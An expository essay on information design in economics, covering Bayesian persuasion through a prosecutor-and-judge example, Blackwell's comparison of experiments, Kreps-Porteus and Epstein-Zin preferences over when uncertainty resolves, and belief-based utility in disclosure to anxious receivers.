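# Steering agents that care when uncertainty resolves by controlling what they learn

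## Choosing what another agent learns, and when

Information design is the branch of economic theory about how one party can influence another's decisions by controlling what the other learns. Its standard model comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). One party decides what evidence will be produced. The other sees the evidence, updates its beliefs correctly and does whatever is then best for itself. Neither party pays or lies to the other. Prosecutors, lobbyists and advertisers work roughly this way, as does a school that decides how finely to grade its students.

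People often care about when and how they learn something, as well as how things turn out. A patient leaves a test result unopened for a week, and a football fan records the match and avoids anyone who might know the score. For such agents, the timing and manner of an answer are part of what they are choosing, so whoever controls the answer has another way to influence them. This influence is absent when agents care only about outcomes, as most work in the field assumes.

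### The persuasion model

The *sender* decides what information the *receiver* gets, and when. The receiver then updates its beliefs and chooses an action. The *state* is the fact about the world that the receiver is uncertain about. Both parties start with the same probabilities for the possible states, called the *prior*. The receiver's payoff depends on its action and the state. The sender's payoff may depend on both too, but the two parties can want different things. The sender cannot pay the receiver or change what the receiver gets from any action, so it can influence the receiver only through information.

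A *signal* specifies the probability of each message in each state. The receiver learns the state exactly if each state has its own message, and learns nothing if the message probabilities are the same in every state. A noisy medical test falls between these extremes. When a message arrives, the receiver applies Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior probability of each state by the probability of that message in that state, then rescaling the results so that they sum to one. The resulting distribution is the *posterior*.

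The order of moves is important. The sender picks the signal before learning the state, the receiver sees which signal the sender picked, and the resulting message reaches the receiver undistorted. The sender's ability to bind itself in this way is called *commitment*.

The receiver's possible beliefs after a signal, her posteriors, must average out to her prior, the belief she held before it. Suppose a doctor puts the chance of an infection at 10 percent and orders a test. If a positive result would raise her estimate to 50 percent, a negative result must lower it by enough that the average of the two, weighted by how often each result occurs, is still 10 percent. If she expected the test to raise her estimate on average, her estimate should already be higher. Kamenica and Gentzkow called this requirement *Bayes plausibility* and proved that it is the only restriction. For any distribution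 of posteriors with the right average, some signal produces it. The sender can therefore choose directly among these distributions instead of working out which messages to send.

### The prosecutor and the judge

The article's main example has a prosecutor as sender and a judge as receiver. The defendant is guilty with probability 0.3, and both know this. The judge gets 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so she convicts when her probability of guilt is at least 0.5 (ties go in the sender's favour). The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whatever the truth. He designs the investigation by choosing which tests to order and which witnesses to question, and the law requires him to report the full outcome.

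The judge acquits everybody if there is no investigation, and convicts only the guilty, who are 30 percent of defendants, if the investigation is perfectly revealing. The prosecutor can get twice as many convictions as a perfectly revealing investigation would by choosing one with two possible results, *g* and *i*. It always returns *g* for a guilty defendant. For an innocent one, it returns *g* with probability 3/7 and *i* with probability 4/7.

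Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. The investigation returns *g* for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the innocent ones. When the judge sees *g*, her posterior probability of guilt is exactly 0.5, and she convicts. The investigation returns *i* for the other 40 defendants, all innocent, and she acquits them. She convicts 60 percent of defendants, although she knows that 70 percent are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

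The prosecutor can't get a conviction more than 60 percent of the time, because each conviction requires a posterior of at least 0.5 and the posteriors must average 0.3. To reach that limit, he must leave the judge certain of innocence whenever she acquits, since any remaining doubt in those cases could have supported more convictions. He must also leave her exactly indifferent whenever she convicts, since stronger evidence would not help him. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that both features hold in persuasion problems far more generally.

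A graph of the prosecutor's payoff against the judge's probability of guilt gives the same answer, and this method also works in cases where guessing would not. The payoff is 0 below a probability of 0.5 and 1 from 0.5 up. If a signal moves the judge to one of two beliefs, the prosecutor's average payoff is the height, at the prior, of the straight line joining the points on the graph at those beliefs. The best line joins (0, 0) to (0.5, 1), and its height at the prior of 0.3 is 0.6.

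Repeating this for every possible prior gives a new curve that rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the prior goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays flat. This curve is the smallest concave function lying on or above the original graph, and finding it is called *concavification*. Its height at the prior is the highest expected payoff the sender can get from any signal, and the gap between the two curves there is the sender's gain from persuasion. At a prior of 0.3 the gap is 0.6. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) works through the same example and points out that the gap is zero from 0.5 upwards, since the judge would convict without any prompting.

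If the sender's payoff is concave in the receiver's belief, the graph is already its own concave cover, so the sender should disclose nothing. If it is convex, the best lines run between the extreme beliefs, so the sender should disclose everything. However, nobody can draw the graph once there are more than two or three states, and Dworczak and Kolotilin (2023), in *The Persuasion Duality*, call concavification attractive as a concept but not always tractable.

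All of this depends on the prosecutor's commitment to report the result truthfully. Suppose instead that he saw the result in private and could report whatever he liked. He wants a conviction in every case, so he would always report *g*, and the judge would learn nothing from it. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) states that in this version of the game the judge ignores the prosecutor and always acquits. The conviction rate therefore falls from 60 percent to zero.

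Kamenica and Gentzkow concede that the commitment assumption is strong and defend it with examples. American prosecutors have a constitutional duty to disclose evidence that favours the accused. Drug companies must register a trial's design before they enrol anyone, and a soft-drink maker that holds a public taste test cannot hide the result. When the sender cannot commit, the model still gives an upper bound on what it could gain by communicating. A sender who controls timing must commit to more than the prosecutor does, because promising to announce something on Friday also means promising not to reveal it earlier.

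### Why an ordinary receiver never refuses free information

The prosecutor's investigation neither helps nor harms the judge. Without it, she acquits everyone and is right about 70 defendants in 100. With it, she convicts 60, half of them wrongly, and acquits 40, all of them rightly, so she is again right about 70. Such an investigation never harms a receiver of the ordinary kind.

Experiment A is more informative than experiment B if one could reproduce B by adding noise to A's results, where the noise has nothing to do with the state. In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), the statistician David Blackwell proved that anyone facing any decision can then do at least as well with A as with B. He also proved the converse for two states: if A is at least as good as B for every decision, then B is a noisy copy of A. He left open whether the converse held with more states. Sherman and Stein then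 proved that it does for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) gave a new proof without that restriction. Since an experiment that reveals nothing is a noisy copy of any other, free information can never make such a decision-maker worse off.

The reason lies in the judge's payoff. As guilt becomes more likely, her chance of being right falls linearly if she acquits and rises linearly if she convicts. She takes the better option at each belief, so her payoff is V-shaped, with its lowest point at 0.5. The maximum of several linear functions is always convex, and spreading beliefs around their average never lowers the average value of a convex function. At a belief of 0.3, the judge's payoff is 0.7. The prosecutor's signal moves her to belief 0, where her payoff is 1, with probability 0.4, and to belief 0.5, where her payoff is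 0.5, with probability 0.6. Her average payoff is still 0.7 because both beliefs lie on the same arm of the V. Full disclosure would move her to belief 0 or 1 and give her a payoff of 1.

Blackwell's theorem concerns the *instrumental value* of information, its value for making better decisions. The theorem's guarantee holds only if the receiver chooses afresh at every posterior and the payoffs depend only on the action and the state. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) shows that more informative data can do harm under a fixed rule that fails the first condition. The same paper states the theorem for losses that do not depend on the data, and this second condition matters most for agents who care how they find things out. If a receiver minds hearing a particular message, or holding the belief it produces, then information also has an *intrinsic* value or cost, apart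 from any decision, and the guarantee no longer applies.

It follows from the theorem, as Whitmeyer (2023) observes in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, that an agent that is worse off with a more informative experiment cannot be a Bayesian maximiser of expected utility. Somebody who would pay to keep the envelope shut therefore departs from that model, but the payment alone does not show whether the difference is in how she updates or in what she wants.

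### Why spreading a signal over time changes nothing

Persuasion usually takes several rounds, as when prosecutors gather evidence in stages or firms run many advertisements. In the working-paper version of *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2009) considered a sender who sends messages over any number of periods to a receiver who acts once, after the last message. The receiver's action depends only on its belief at that moment. Any sequence of messages produces a distribution of final posteriors that averages to the prior, so a single signal could produce the same distribution and give both parties the same expected payoffs.

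The intermediate steps matter little in the prosecutor's case. Suppose he reports in two rounds. The first moves the judge's probability of guilt from 0.3 to either 0.2 or 0.4, with equal chances. From 0.2, the second round moves it to 0.5 with probability 0.4 and otherwise to 0. From 0.4, it moves to 0.5 with probability 0.8 and otherwise to 0. The judge therefore ends at 0.5, and convicts, with probability 0.6. The prosecutor could add more rounds without changing this probability.

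The argument fails if the receiver also acts along the way, because the payoffs then depend on its beliefs at every stage. Kamenica and Gentzkow left that harder case unsolved. The argument also relies on Bayes' rule. Azrieli and Das (2026) prove in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* that a sender can gain from sequential disclosure when the receiver updates with certain systematic biases. The conclusion can also fail for a receiver that updates perfectly and acts only at the end, if it cares about how its beliefs change before then.

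### One prize, three schedules

A receiver holds a ticket for a prize worth 1 with probability 0.5 and otherwise nothing. News can arrive in two periods, and any prize is paid on a fixed date after the second, regardless of what the receiver has heard. Nothing the receiver does in the meantime affects the prize, and early news wouldn't help it plan. The sender controls only the *disclosure schedule*, which assigns signals to periods. Three schedules are enough to distinguish most kinds of receiver.

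| Schedule | Probability of the prize after period 1 | Probability of the prize after period 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement at once | 0 or 1 | same as after period 1 |
| Announcement at the end | 0.5 | 0 or 1 |
| Two steps | 0.25 or 0.75 | 0 or 1 |

In the two-step schedule, the sender gives an encouraging hint with probability 0.75 if the ticket has won and 0.25 if it has lost, then reveals the result in period 2. The two hints are equally likely, and by Bayes' rule the receiver believes the ticket has won with probability 0.75 after an encouraging hint and 0.25 after a discouraging one. Each sequence of probabilities that the receiver might hold is a *belief path*, and this schedule has four. The receiver hears an encouraging hint and wins with probability 0.375, and hears a discouraging hint and loses with the same probability. The two paths with a misleading hint each have probability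 0.125. The other two schedules have only two paths each, because all the uncertainty resolves in a single period. This is called *one-shot resolution*, while the two-step schedule is an example of *gradual resolution*.

An ordinary receiver is indifferent among the three schedules. Under each, it has a one-half chance of getting the prize, the prize arrives on the same date, and the receiver has no decision to make that better or earlier information could improve. This is true even if the receiver is risk-averse, because the risk is the same in every row.

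### Two ways to influence a choice

The prosecutor influences the judge by changing the belief she acts on. He makes that belief equal 0.5 more often than it otherwise would, and at 0.5 she convicts, as he wants. Bayes plausibility limits what he can achieve, and so does the judge's own interest, since she convicts only when conviction is at least as good for her as acquittal.

Suppose the sender offers a choice between two tickets with the same even chance of winning. One has a prize of 1 and gives the result at once, while the other has a prize of 1.05 and gives the result at the end. A receiver that doesn't care when it learns the result takes the larger prize. A receiver that hates waiting may take the smaller one, even though it has correct beliefs about both tickets' prizes, chances and schedules. The utility a receiver gets from the schedule itself, apart from the outcome, is the option's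 *schedule value*. The sender can raise or lower this value by changing when the receiver learns the result, without changing the prize.

The limits on the sender's influence are also different. The sender can influence the receiver without first changing its beliefs, because the receiver chooses before any news arrives. The sender's influence depends on how much the receiver cares about the schedule compared with how much it loses by taking the poorer option. A receiver that cares a little will give up at most 0.05, but one that cares a great deal might give up far more. Commitment still matters, because a promised schedule won't sway a receiver that expects the sender to break it.

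From here on, the main subject is this second kind of influence. Part of the mathematics carries over. Kamenica and Gentzkow noted that, once the problem is a choice among distributions of posteriors, it resembles behavioural-economics models of agents with explicit preferences over beliefs. But the distribution of final posteriors no longer describes everything that matters, because the three schedules share the same distribution and differ only in their belief paths.

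Receivers can care about the paths their beliefs take in four main ways. Some want the answer early, or late, whatever it turns out to be. Others get utility from the beliefs they hold, like a lottery ticket-holder who is happiest while the prize still seems possible and would rather not hear the result. A third kind enjoys changes in its beliefs, either the suspense of expecting them to shift in the next period or the surprise when they have just shifted. A fourth kind treats every change in its prospects as good or bad news, and bad news hurts it more than equally good news pleases it.

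## Agents who want uncertainty resolved early or late

Kreps and Porteus (1978), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*, change only the ordinary theory's definition of a lottery to model an agent that wants to learn an outcome early or late. The ordinary theory defines a lottery as a list of prizes with their probabilities, so two tickets with the same prizes, odds and payment date are the same lottery, even if one is drawn today and the other next month. Kreps and Porteus treat them as different lotteries, so an agent can prefer one to the other.

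These objects are *temporal lotteries*. *The Thrill of Gradual Learning* (Gul, Natenzon and colleagues, 2022) defines a one-stage temporal lottery as a probability distribution over prizes. A two-stage one is a probability distribution over one-stage lotteries, and so on. The three schedules for the even-chance ticket are different two-stage lotteries because the first period's news leaves the receiver with different chances of winning under each.

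### Working backwards from the last period

The value of a temporal lottery depends on the agent's *interim expected utility*, x, which is the ordinary expected utility of whatever is still uncertain just after the first piece of news. To find the value, we apply an increasing function φ to each possible x, average the results over the possible first pieces of news, and apply the inverse of φ to the average. The inverse puts the answer back into the units of the prize and doesn't change which lottery the agent prefers. In symbols, the value is φ⁻¹(E[φ(x)]).

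If φ is a straight line, the two stages of averaging reduce to one, and the agent is the ordinary receiver, who doesn't care when news arrives. If φ is convex, its average over spread-out values of x is higher than its value at their mean. Early news spreads x out, so the agent wants news early. If φ is concave, spreading x out lowers the average of φ, so the agent would rather wait.

*The Structure of Preferences and Attitudes towards the Timing of the Resolution* (Chew and Epstein, 1989) gives a more general version in which φ can also depend on what the agent consumes in the meantime. If news can arrive on more than two dates, the agent repeats the calculation working backward from the last date, using the value at each date as an input at the date before.

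### An announcement date that decides the choice

Suppose φ(x) = x² and the ticket pays 1 with probability 0.5. The prize has utility 1, so the interim expected utility is the probability of winning given the first period's news.

| Schedule | Interim expected utility | Average of φ | Value of the ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement at once | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.707 |
| Two steps | 0.25 or 0.75 | 0.3125 | 0.559 |
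| Announcement at the end | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The receiver now chooses between this ticket and a sure 0.55, paid on the same date as the prize. The sure amount leaves nothing to find out, so it is worth 0.55 under every schedule. The receiver takes the ticket if the answer comes at once and the sure amount if it comes at the end. The odds, the prize and the payment date are the same in both cases, so a sender can determine the receiver's choice by setting only the announcement date.

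The same reversal happens for any sure amount between 0.5 and 0.707. A sender who wants the receiver to take the ticket instead of 0.55 needs to promise only part of the answer early. An early hint that moves the probability of winning to 0.27 or 0.73, with the rest left to the end, makes the ticket worth 0.5504. The prosecutor likewise gave the judge evidence just strong enough to convict.

A receiver with φ(x) = √x prefers late resolution instead. It values the ticket at 0.25 if the result is announced at once, 0.467 if it is revealed in two steps, and 0.5 if it is announced at the end. Offered a choice between the ticket and a sure 0.4, it takes the ticket only if the sender promises to reveal nothing, or no more than a hint, before the end.

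A receiver who values an even chance of 1 at 0.707 does not necessarily love gambling, because these figures are in units of utility, not money. Suppose the prize is £100 and the utility of m pounds is √(m/100), as for a fairly cautious person. With φ(x) = x², the ticket is then worth £50 if the answer comes at once and £25 if it comes at the end. This receiver is neutral towards risks that resolve early and averse to risks that resolve late. The function φ measures the gap between these two attitudes, so a receiver can prefer early answers whatever their attitude to risk in the ordinary sense.

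### The best schedule for a given φ

By Bayes plausibility, the interim expected utilities must average to the receiver's initial expected utility. The sender can therefore find the schedule the receiver values most by concavifying φ, as the prosecutor concavified his own payoff. If φ is convex, full disclosure at once is best for the receiver and no disclosure until the end is worst, and the order reverses if φ is concave.

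Some functions are neither concave nor convex. For example, φ(x) = 0.5 + 4(x − 0.5)³ is concave below 0.5 and convex above it. At even odds, disclosing everything immediately and disclosing nothing until the end both give an average of 0.5. But the line that touches the curve at 0.25 and meets it again at 1 reaches 0.625 at even odds. The best schedule is therefore an early announcement that either confirms a win, with probability 1/3, or lowers the chance of winning to 0.25, with the remaining uncertainty resolved at the end. If the chance of winning starts at 0.25 or less, the sender should disclose nothing early.

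The Kreps–Porteus model also rules out some preferences about how news arrives. Suppose the receiver has picked one of three closed boxes. Opening that box first reveals the result at once, while opening the other two first, one at a time, reveals it gradually. When only one box holds a prize, the gradual route starts with either decisive bad news or mild encouragement. When two boxes hold prizes, it starts with either decisive good news or mild discouragement. Gul and colleagues show that a Kreps–Porteus agent must choose the same way in both cases, because each comparison depends on whether φ(1/2) is below 1/2. Nor can such an agent be indifferent to the date but want to hear everything in one go, since indifference to the date at all odds forces φ to be a straight line.

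### The version used in finance

Financial economists mostly use the utility function from Epstein and Zin (1989), *Substitution, Risk Aversion, and the Temporal Behavior of Consumption and Asset Returns*. Utility at date t combines consumption at that date with the value of what comes next: Uₜ^ρ = (1 − β)cₜ^ρ + β(E[Uₜ₊₁^α])^(ρ/α). Here β is the weight on the future, and 1 − α is the coefficient of relative risk aversion. The elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures how readily the agent moves consumption between dates, is 1/(1 − ρ). The ordinary model requires α = ρ, so an agent that dislikes risk must also dislike uneven consumption over time. Epstein and Zin let the two parameters differ, and when they do, the agent cares when uncertainty resolves. It prefers early resolution exactly when its risk aversion exceeds the reciprocal of its elasticity. Duffie and Epstein (1992)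 regard this preference about timing as an acceptable drawback of the added flexibility.

### What an early answer is worth

In *How Much Would You Pay to Resolve Long-Run Risk?*, Epstein, Farhi and Strzalecki (2014) asked how much consumption a person would give up to have uncertainty resolved early. In their thought experiment, a person's lifetime consumption is uncertain, and she normally learns it month by month. She can instead have all the uncertainty resolved next month if she gives up a fixed fraction of her consumption now and in every later period. The largest fraction she would give up is the *timing premium*, which equals 1 − U/U*, where U is her utility with gradual resolution and U* is her utility with early resolution. The uncertainty concerns consumption, not income, so she can't use the early information to save or plan better.

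The receiver with φ(x) = x² also has a timing premium. It values an early ticket with a prize of 0.707 as much as a late ticket with a prize of 1, so it would give up 29 percent of the prize to learn the outcome immediately.

Epstein and colleagues computed the premium for parameter values that economists had already chosen to fit stock and bond returns.

| Model of consumption growth | Relative risk aversion | Elasticity of substitution | Timing premium |
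|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run risks, constant volatility | 7.5 or 10 | 1.5 | 23% or 29% |
| Long-run risks, changing volatility | 7.5 or 10 | 1.5 | 24% or 31% |
| Independent growth each month | 7.5 or 10 | 1.5 | 6.8% or 9.5% |
| Rare disasters, constant probability | 4 | 2 | 18% |
| Rare disasters, persistent changes in probability | 3 | 1 | 42% |

In the long-run risks model, small shocks to the growth rate of consumption persist for years, so a large part of the uncertainty takes a long time to resolve. This persistence accounts for most of the difference between the rows. With an elasticity of exactly 1 and constant volatility, the premium has an exact formula, and at the standard parameter values the persistent shocks make its exponent about 4.7 times as large. The premium can also be negative. With independent growth, a risk aversion of 1 and an elasticity of 0.1, the agent would give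 up 1.2 percent to have the uncertainty resolved later.

The same long-run risks agents would give up 48 to 57 percent of their consumption to eliminate the risk altogether, and about half as much to learn the outcomes early with every risk still in place.

Epstein and colleagues don't believe people would pay such sums, and they present the figures as a reason to distrust the parameter values. Introspecting, they ask "why should I give up 25 percent… just to know earlier", though they admit that introspection is subjective. In 2014 they knew of no market or experimental evidence on the strength of the preference, as opposed to its direction. The premiums can be smaller if the elasticity is close to the reciprocal of risk aversion, but the long-run risks model then gets interest rates wrong.

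Epstein and colleagues argue that recursive utility models can't accommodate anxiety, the obvious explanation for a large premium. Anxiety is presumably worse when the wait is longer, so an anxious person would value the same risk differently as its date drew nearer, and might reverse an earlier decision for that reason alone. Recursive utility rules out such changes. If anxiety leads people to name a high premium, the part due to anxiety doesn't support the model.

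### Why the agent carries out its plan

A *dynamically consistent* agent makes a plan and still wants to follow it when the time comes. Chew and Epstein state the condition for two periods. Suppose a coin toss in the first period leads either to a fixed prospect or to one the agent chooses. Before the toss, the agent should prefer to plan for one prospect over another exactly when it would choose that prospect after the toss.

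The Kreps–Porteus agent meets this condition because φ is increasing, and applying an increasing function to two options can't change their order. Suppose tails gives nothing and heads gives a choice between a sure 0.55 and the even-chance ticket, whose result comes in the second period. Before the toss, the agent plans to take the sure amount, since φ(0.55) is 0.3025, φ(0.5) is 0.25, and tails contributes the same either way. After heads, it compares 0.55 with 0.5 and still takes the sure amount. Because its later choices match its plans, the agent can solve a long problem by working backwards from the last decision. *Dynamic Choice Theory and Dynamic Programming* (Kreps and Porteus, 1979) extended the theory from single lotteries to strategies for such problems.

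This matters for whether others can exploit the agent. A money pump works on somebody who pays to swap A for B and later pays to swap back, perhaps through C, ending up with the original item and less money. The receiver with φ(x) = x² will swap a late ticket with a prize of 1 for an early ticket with a prize of 0.8, because it values the early ticket at 0.566 and the late one at 0.5. It won't pay to reverse the trade, and once the result is out, there is no uncertainty left to trade on.

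A seller can still charge again for the next ticket, and a sender who controls the date can make late disclosure the default so that it can charge for early disclosure. Over many tickets, these fees could add up to a lot. But the agent gets an early answer it didn't already have for each fee, so it never pays to end up back where it started.

### Whether the fee is a mistake

Most people who pay for early information can use it. Whitmeyer and Williams (2024), in *Comparisons of Sequential Experiments for Additively Separable Problems*, study an agent that acts in every period and adds up its payoffs across periods. This agent always does at least as well when the same information arrives stochastically earlier, meaning that the chance of having it by any given date is at least as high. Its willingness to pay for speed is therefore not a sign of a Kreps–Porteus preference about when uncertainty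 resolves. Signs of such a preference would be willingness to pay for delay, or for speed when the information is useless.

The case against accepting a smaller prize to learn the outcome early is that the receiver can't use the information. If it chooses an early ticket with a prize of 1 over a late one with a prize of 1.05, it gets less when it wins and no more when it loses. In *Time Consistency, Temporal Resolution Indifference and the Separation of Time and Risk*, Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026) say that the Kreps–Porteus model builds in a "pure psychic preference" about timing, which they distinguish from the planning value of learning one's income early.

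Chew and Epstein defend caring about when uncertainty resolves with the example of a doctoral student about to leave for a month in France, with everything paid for. The examiners have graded her exams, and she can learn the result before she goes or when she returns. Some students would want to know before leaving and others wouldn't, and Chew and Epstein see nothing irrational in either preference. In their second example, the student has a job offer from one of two universities that she likes equally, but doesn't yet know which. They expect indifference to the timing to be more common here than with exam results. The Kreps–Porteus model predicts indifference in this case, because both answers give the same interim utility and the curvature of φ therefore has no effect. The preference concerns living with good or bad prospects for a month, which is part of the student's life.

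Another defence, from Kreps and Porteus, is that the early answer might be useful for some planning decision that the model leaves out. Epstein and colleagues find this plausible in theory but want a concrete story before they believe it could produce a large premium. The defence also concedes the point in dispute, since an agent with a hidden use for the answer is an ordinary agent facing a more complicated problem.

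A more technical argument for the preference starts from a theorem of Chew and Epstein. Given continuity, an agent that is dynamically consistent and indifferent to timing must follow expected utility. A model that departs from expected utility, for example to describe how people actually choose between gambles, must therefore give up consistency or indifference to timing, and giving up consistency seems worse. Kubler and colleagues reply that the sacrifice may be smaller than it seems. In the standard problem of how much to save and how to invest the savings, they find conditions under which an agent can have separate attitudes to time and risk, be consistent and not care about timing. Reasonable departures from those conditions cause only small inconsistencies.

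The dispute is about what counts as an outcome. If only the prize counts, the smaller early ticket is plainly worse. If the month of knowing or not knowing counts too, the receiver gave up some of the prize for something it wanted, as people do when they pay for a better seat at a play even though the seat doesn't change the ending. Checking the agent's choices for consistency can't resolve the dispute, because they are consistent on either reading.

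One weakness of the defence is that any odd choice looks reasonable once somebody adds a taste for it. The Kreps–Porteus taste partly avoids this problem because it yields testable predictions, such as matching choices in the two box problems. The defence also covers only agents that spend their own money. A pension trustee who accepts a lower return to hear the results sooner satisfies her own taste at the pensioners' expense.

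## Agents whose utility depends on what they believe

A Kreps–Porteus agent may prefer to learn an outcome early, but anxiety about waiting cannot be its reason. *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings* (Caplin and Leahy, 2001) extends expected utility theory to people who feel hope or dread before they learn the outcome.

In ordinary expected utility theory, an outcome is something that happens, such as falling ill. In *psychological expected utility*, an outcome also includes what the person felt beforehand, which depends on what she believed. Falling ill after a month of hope is therefore a different outcome from falling ill after a month of dread. The person still updates by Bayes' rule and chooses the option with the highest expected utility. Utility that depends directly on beliefs is called *belief-based utility*.

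### Hope and dread as part of the outcome

Caplin (2011), in *From Psychological to Perceptual Expected Utility Theory*, gives the example of a patient who may have an incurable disease that would begin in ten years. Nothing she learns now can prevent it. Let p be her probability of being free of the disease. Her utility is αp + (1 − α) if she is free of it and βp if she has it. Hope raises her utility in both cases, and the weights α and β, both between 0 and 1, measure how much it does so in each. Her expected utility at belief p is K(p) = Δp² + (1 − Δ)p, where Δ = α − β.

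A test that is equally likely to raise or lower p by δ changes her expected utility by Δδ², so she wants every such test if α is larger than β and refuses every one if it is smaller. A more informative test makes her more hopeful if she is healthy and less hopeful if she is ill. These two effects are equal once weighted by their probabilities, so she gains only if hope is worth more to her when she is healthy. If Δ is −0.3 and her chances are even, a conclusive test lowers her expected utility by 0.075, on a scale from 0 (ill and certain of it) to 1 (healthy and certain of it).

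The curve K works much like φ in the Kreps–Porteus model, since a convex K makes the agent want news and a concave K makes her avoid it. But φ applies to the agent's prospects, while belief-based utility can depend on any belief. Chew and Epstein's student, who is waiting to hear which of two equally good universities has hired her, can therefore want to know now simply because she dislikes being unsure. The Kreps–Porteus model rules this out.

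Caplin models Kim Witte's proposal that a frightening health message leads people either to protect themselves or to stop paying attention. In his model, fear is the probability of illness multiplied by its harm and by the attention the person gives it. Taking precautions lowers the probability but makes her think about the illness more. Suppose the harm and her initial attention both equal 1, and precautions raise her attention to 1.5. Cutting the risk from 40 to 10 percent then lowers her fear from 0.4 to 0.15, but cutting it only to 35 percent raises her fear to 0.525. A more alarming message magnifies both changes, so it encourages precautions that greatly reduce the risk and discourages those that reduce it only slightly.

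Caplin and Leahy also show that anticipatory feelings can make a person's plans inconsistent over time. Suppose she will choose in a month between a sure utility of 0.5 and a gamble with an expected utility of 0.55, and that expecting to gamble would lower her utility by 0.1 through worry. Today she prefers the sure option, because worry reduces the gamble's value to 0.45. In a month the worry will be past, and she will prefer the gamble. She would pay up to 0.05 today to commit to the sure option, and up to 0.05 in a month to undo the commitment. A seller who offers both services can charge her twice and leave her with the gamble she would have taken anyway. She can avoid this by foreseeing the second sale, which a Kreps–Porteus agent doesn't need to do.

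### Liking information and having a use for it

Lipnowski and Mathevet (2018), in *Disclosure to a Psychological Audience*, ask what an adviser should tell someone with belief-based utility if the adviser wants only what is best for that person. Many details here come from their 2015 working paper of the same title. They think it is reasonable to assume that advisers can commit in advance to what they will disclose when a regulator sets the rules for somebody else, or when patients have a legal right to see their results, so that a doctor's only real choice is which tests to order.

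The receiver's utility is u(a, ν), where a is the action and ν is the posterior belief she holds when she acts. For an ordinary receiver, u is linear in ν for each action because it is an average over states, but here it can be curved. If u is convex in ν for every action, she likes information for its own sake, and if it is concave for every action, she dislikes information for its own sake.

Whether the agent wants the information overall depends on a different function, U(ν), her utility at belief ν when she takes her best action. Lipnowski and Mathevet illustrate the difference with a speaker who could find out, five minutes before his talk, whether his slides contain embarrassing typos. He wants to know if he has his laptop and can fix them, but otherwise he would rather not, since knowing would only make him self-conscious.

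Their worked example has two states, 0 and 1, and the receiver tries to guess the state with a number between 0 and 1. With ν the probability of state 1, her utility is

u(a, ν) = kν(1 − ν) − E[(state − a)²].

The term ν(1 − ν) is the variance of her belief, which is largest at 0.5 and zero when she is certain. A positive k means she likes being unsure, so she dislikes information for its own sake. But she also loses the square of her guessing error, and information helps her by reducing that loss. Her best guess is ν, which gives an expected squared error of ν(1 − ν). The two terms combine into U(ν) = (k − 1)ν(1 − ν).

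| k, at a prior of 0.5 | Told nothing | Told everything, guess fixed at 0.5 | Told everything, free to change her guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.125 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |

The sender should tell her everything if k is below 1, which makes U convex, and nothing if k is above 1, which makes U concave. At k = 1 she is indifferent to how much she learns. With k = 0.5 she is in the speaker's position. She would refuse information she couldn't use, but wants all of it when she can use it. Partial disclosure is never strictly best here, but only because the psychological harm and the practical benefit are proportional to the same function.

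The adviser's problem is also easy when the agent likes information for its own sake. The adviser should then disclose everything, since being able to use the information only adds to its value. Otherwise, the adviser can apply concavification to U. The problem is hard when information is unpleasant but useful and the two effects have different shapes as functions of the agent's beliefs.

### Why merging messages can change the choice

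In ordinary persuasion problems, the sender can replace every message with a recommendation to take the action that message would have led to. Economists call this the *revelation principle*. The replacement works because an ordinary receiver who finds the same action best at two beliefs also finds it best at any mixture of them. The prosecutor therefore never needs more than two messages, one for each verdict.

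Lipnowski and Mathevet give an example in which replacing messages with action recommendations fails. The receiver can take action 0, which is worth 0, or action 1, which is worth ν(1 − ν) − 1/9 when her belief is ν. Action 1 is better only when she is fairly unsure, with ν between about 0.13 and 0.87. Her prior is 0.6. A signal moves her belief to 0.1 with probability 3/8 and to 0.9 with probability 5/8, and she takes action 0 either way. If the sender replaced both messages with "take action 0", she would learn nothing and her belief would stay at 0.6. Action 1 is worth about 0.129 at that belief, so she would ignore the recommendation.

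However, recommendations are still enough when the sender is benevolent and the receiver dislikes information for its own sake. Suppose the sender replaces each message in the best possible signal with the action it leads to. If the receiver follows these recommendations, she takes the same actions as before and learns less, which she likes, so she does at least as well. If she could do better still by disobeying, the recommendations would give her more utility than the best possible signal, which is impossible. In the example, she gains by disobeying, so the original signal was not the best one for her.

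A doctor can therefore tell an anxious patient to change her diet without telling her the exact probability of each disease. Both conditions matter. If the receiver likes certainty but has only one available action, she would get the same recommendation in every state and learn nothing, so she needs to be told the facts. And if the sender has aims of its own, it might benefit from a signal that a benevolent sender would never choose.

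*Persuasion of Interacting Receivers* (Zeng, 2026) studies a sender who discloses information to several receivers who affect one another. It gives conditions under which the sender can sort its information into categories finer than the recommended actions and disclose only what relates to those categories, without changing what the receivers do. The result covers receivers with psychological preferences, and Zeng uses it to study disclosure that encourages fairness in groups whose members may be altruistic.

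Lipnowski and Mathevet prove that when there are only two states, a more information-averse person needs less information. For example, if a father is more averse than a mother to learning their unborn child's sex, the doctor can inform the mother and leave her to decide how much to tell him. With more states, the best signals for two such people may not be comparable in informativeness, because hiding one fact can make another easier to bear.

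### Finding the beliefs a sender should aim for

Lipnowski and Mathevet simplify concavification with a *posterior cover*, a collection of convex regions of beliefs such that the receiver's utility is convex within each region. Spreading out her beliefs within a region never makes her worse off, so the sender can replace any belief there with beliefs at the region's corners. The sender then needs to consider only beliefs that are corners of every region containing them. If there are finitely many, choosing among them is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly.

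This works especially well when utility is the sum of a psychological part and an ordinary part. The ordinary part is always convex in beliefs when the receiver responds optimally, so a cover for the psychological part also works for total utility. The sender then has to solve the receiver's decision problem only at the corners of the cover.

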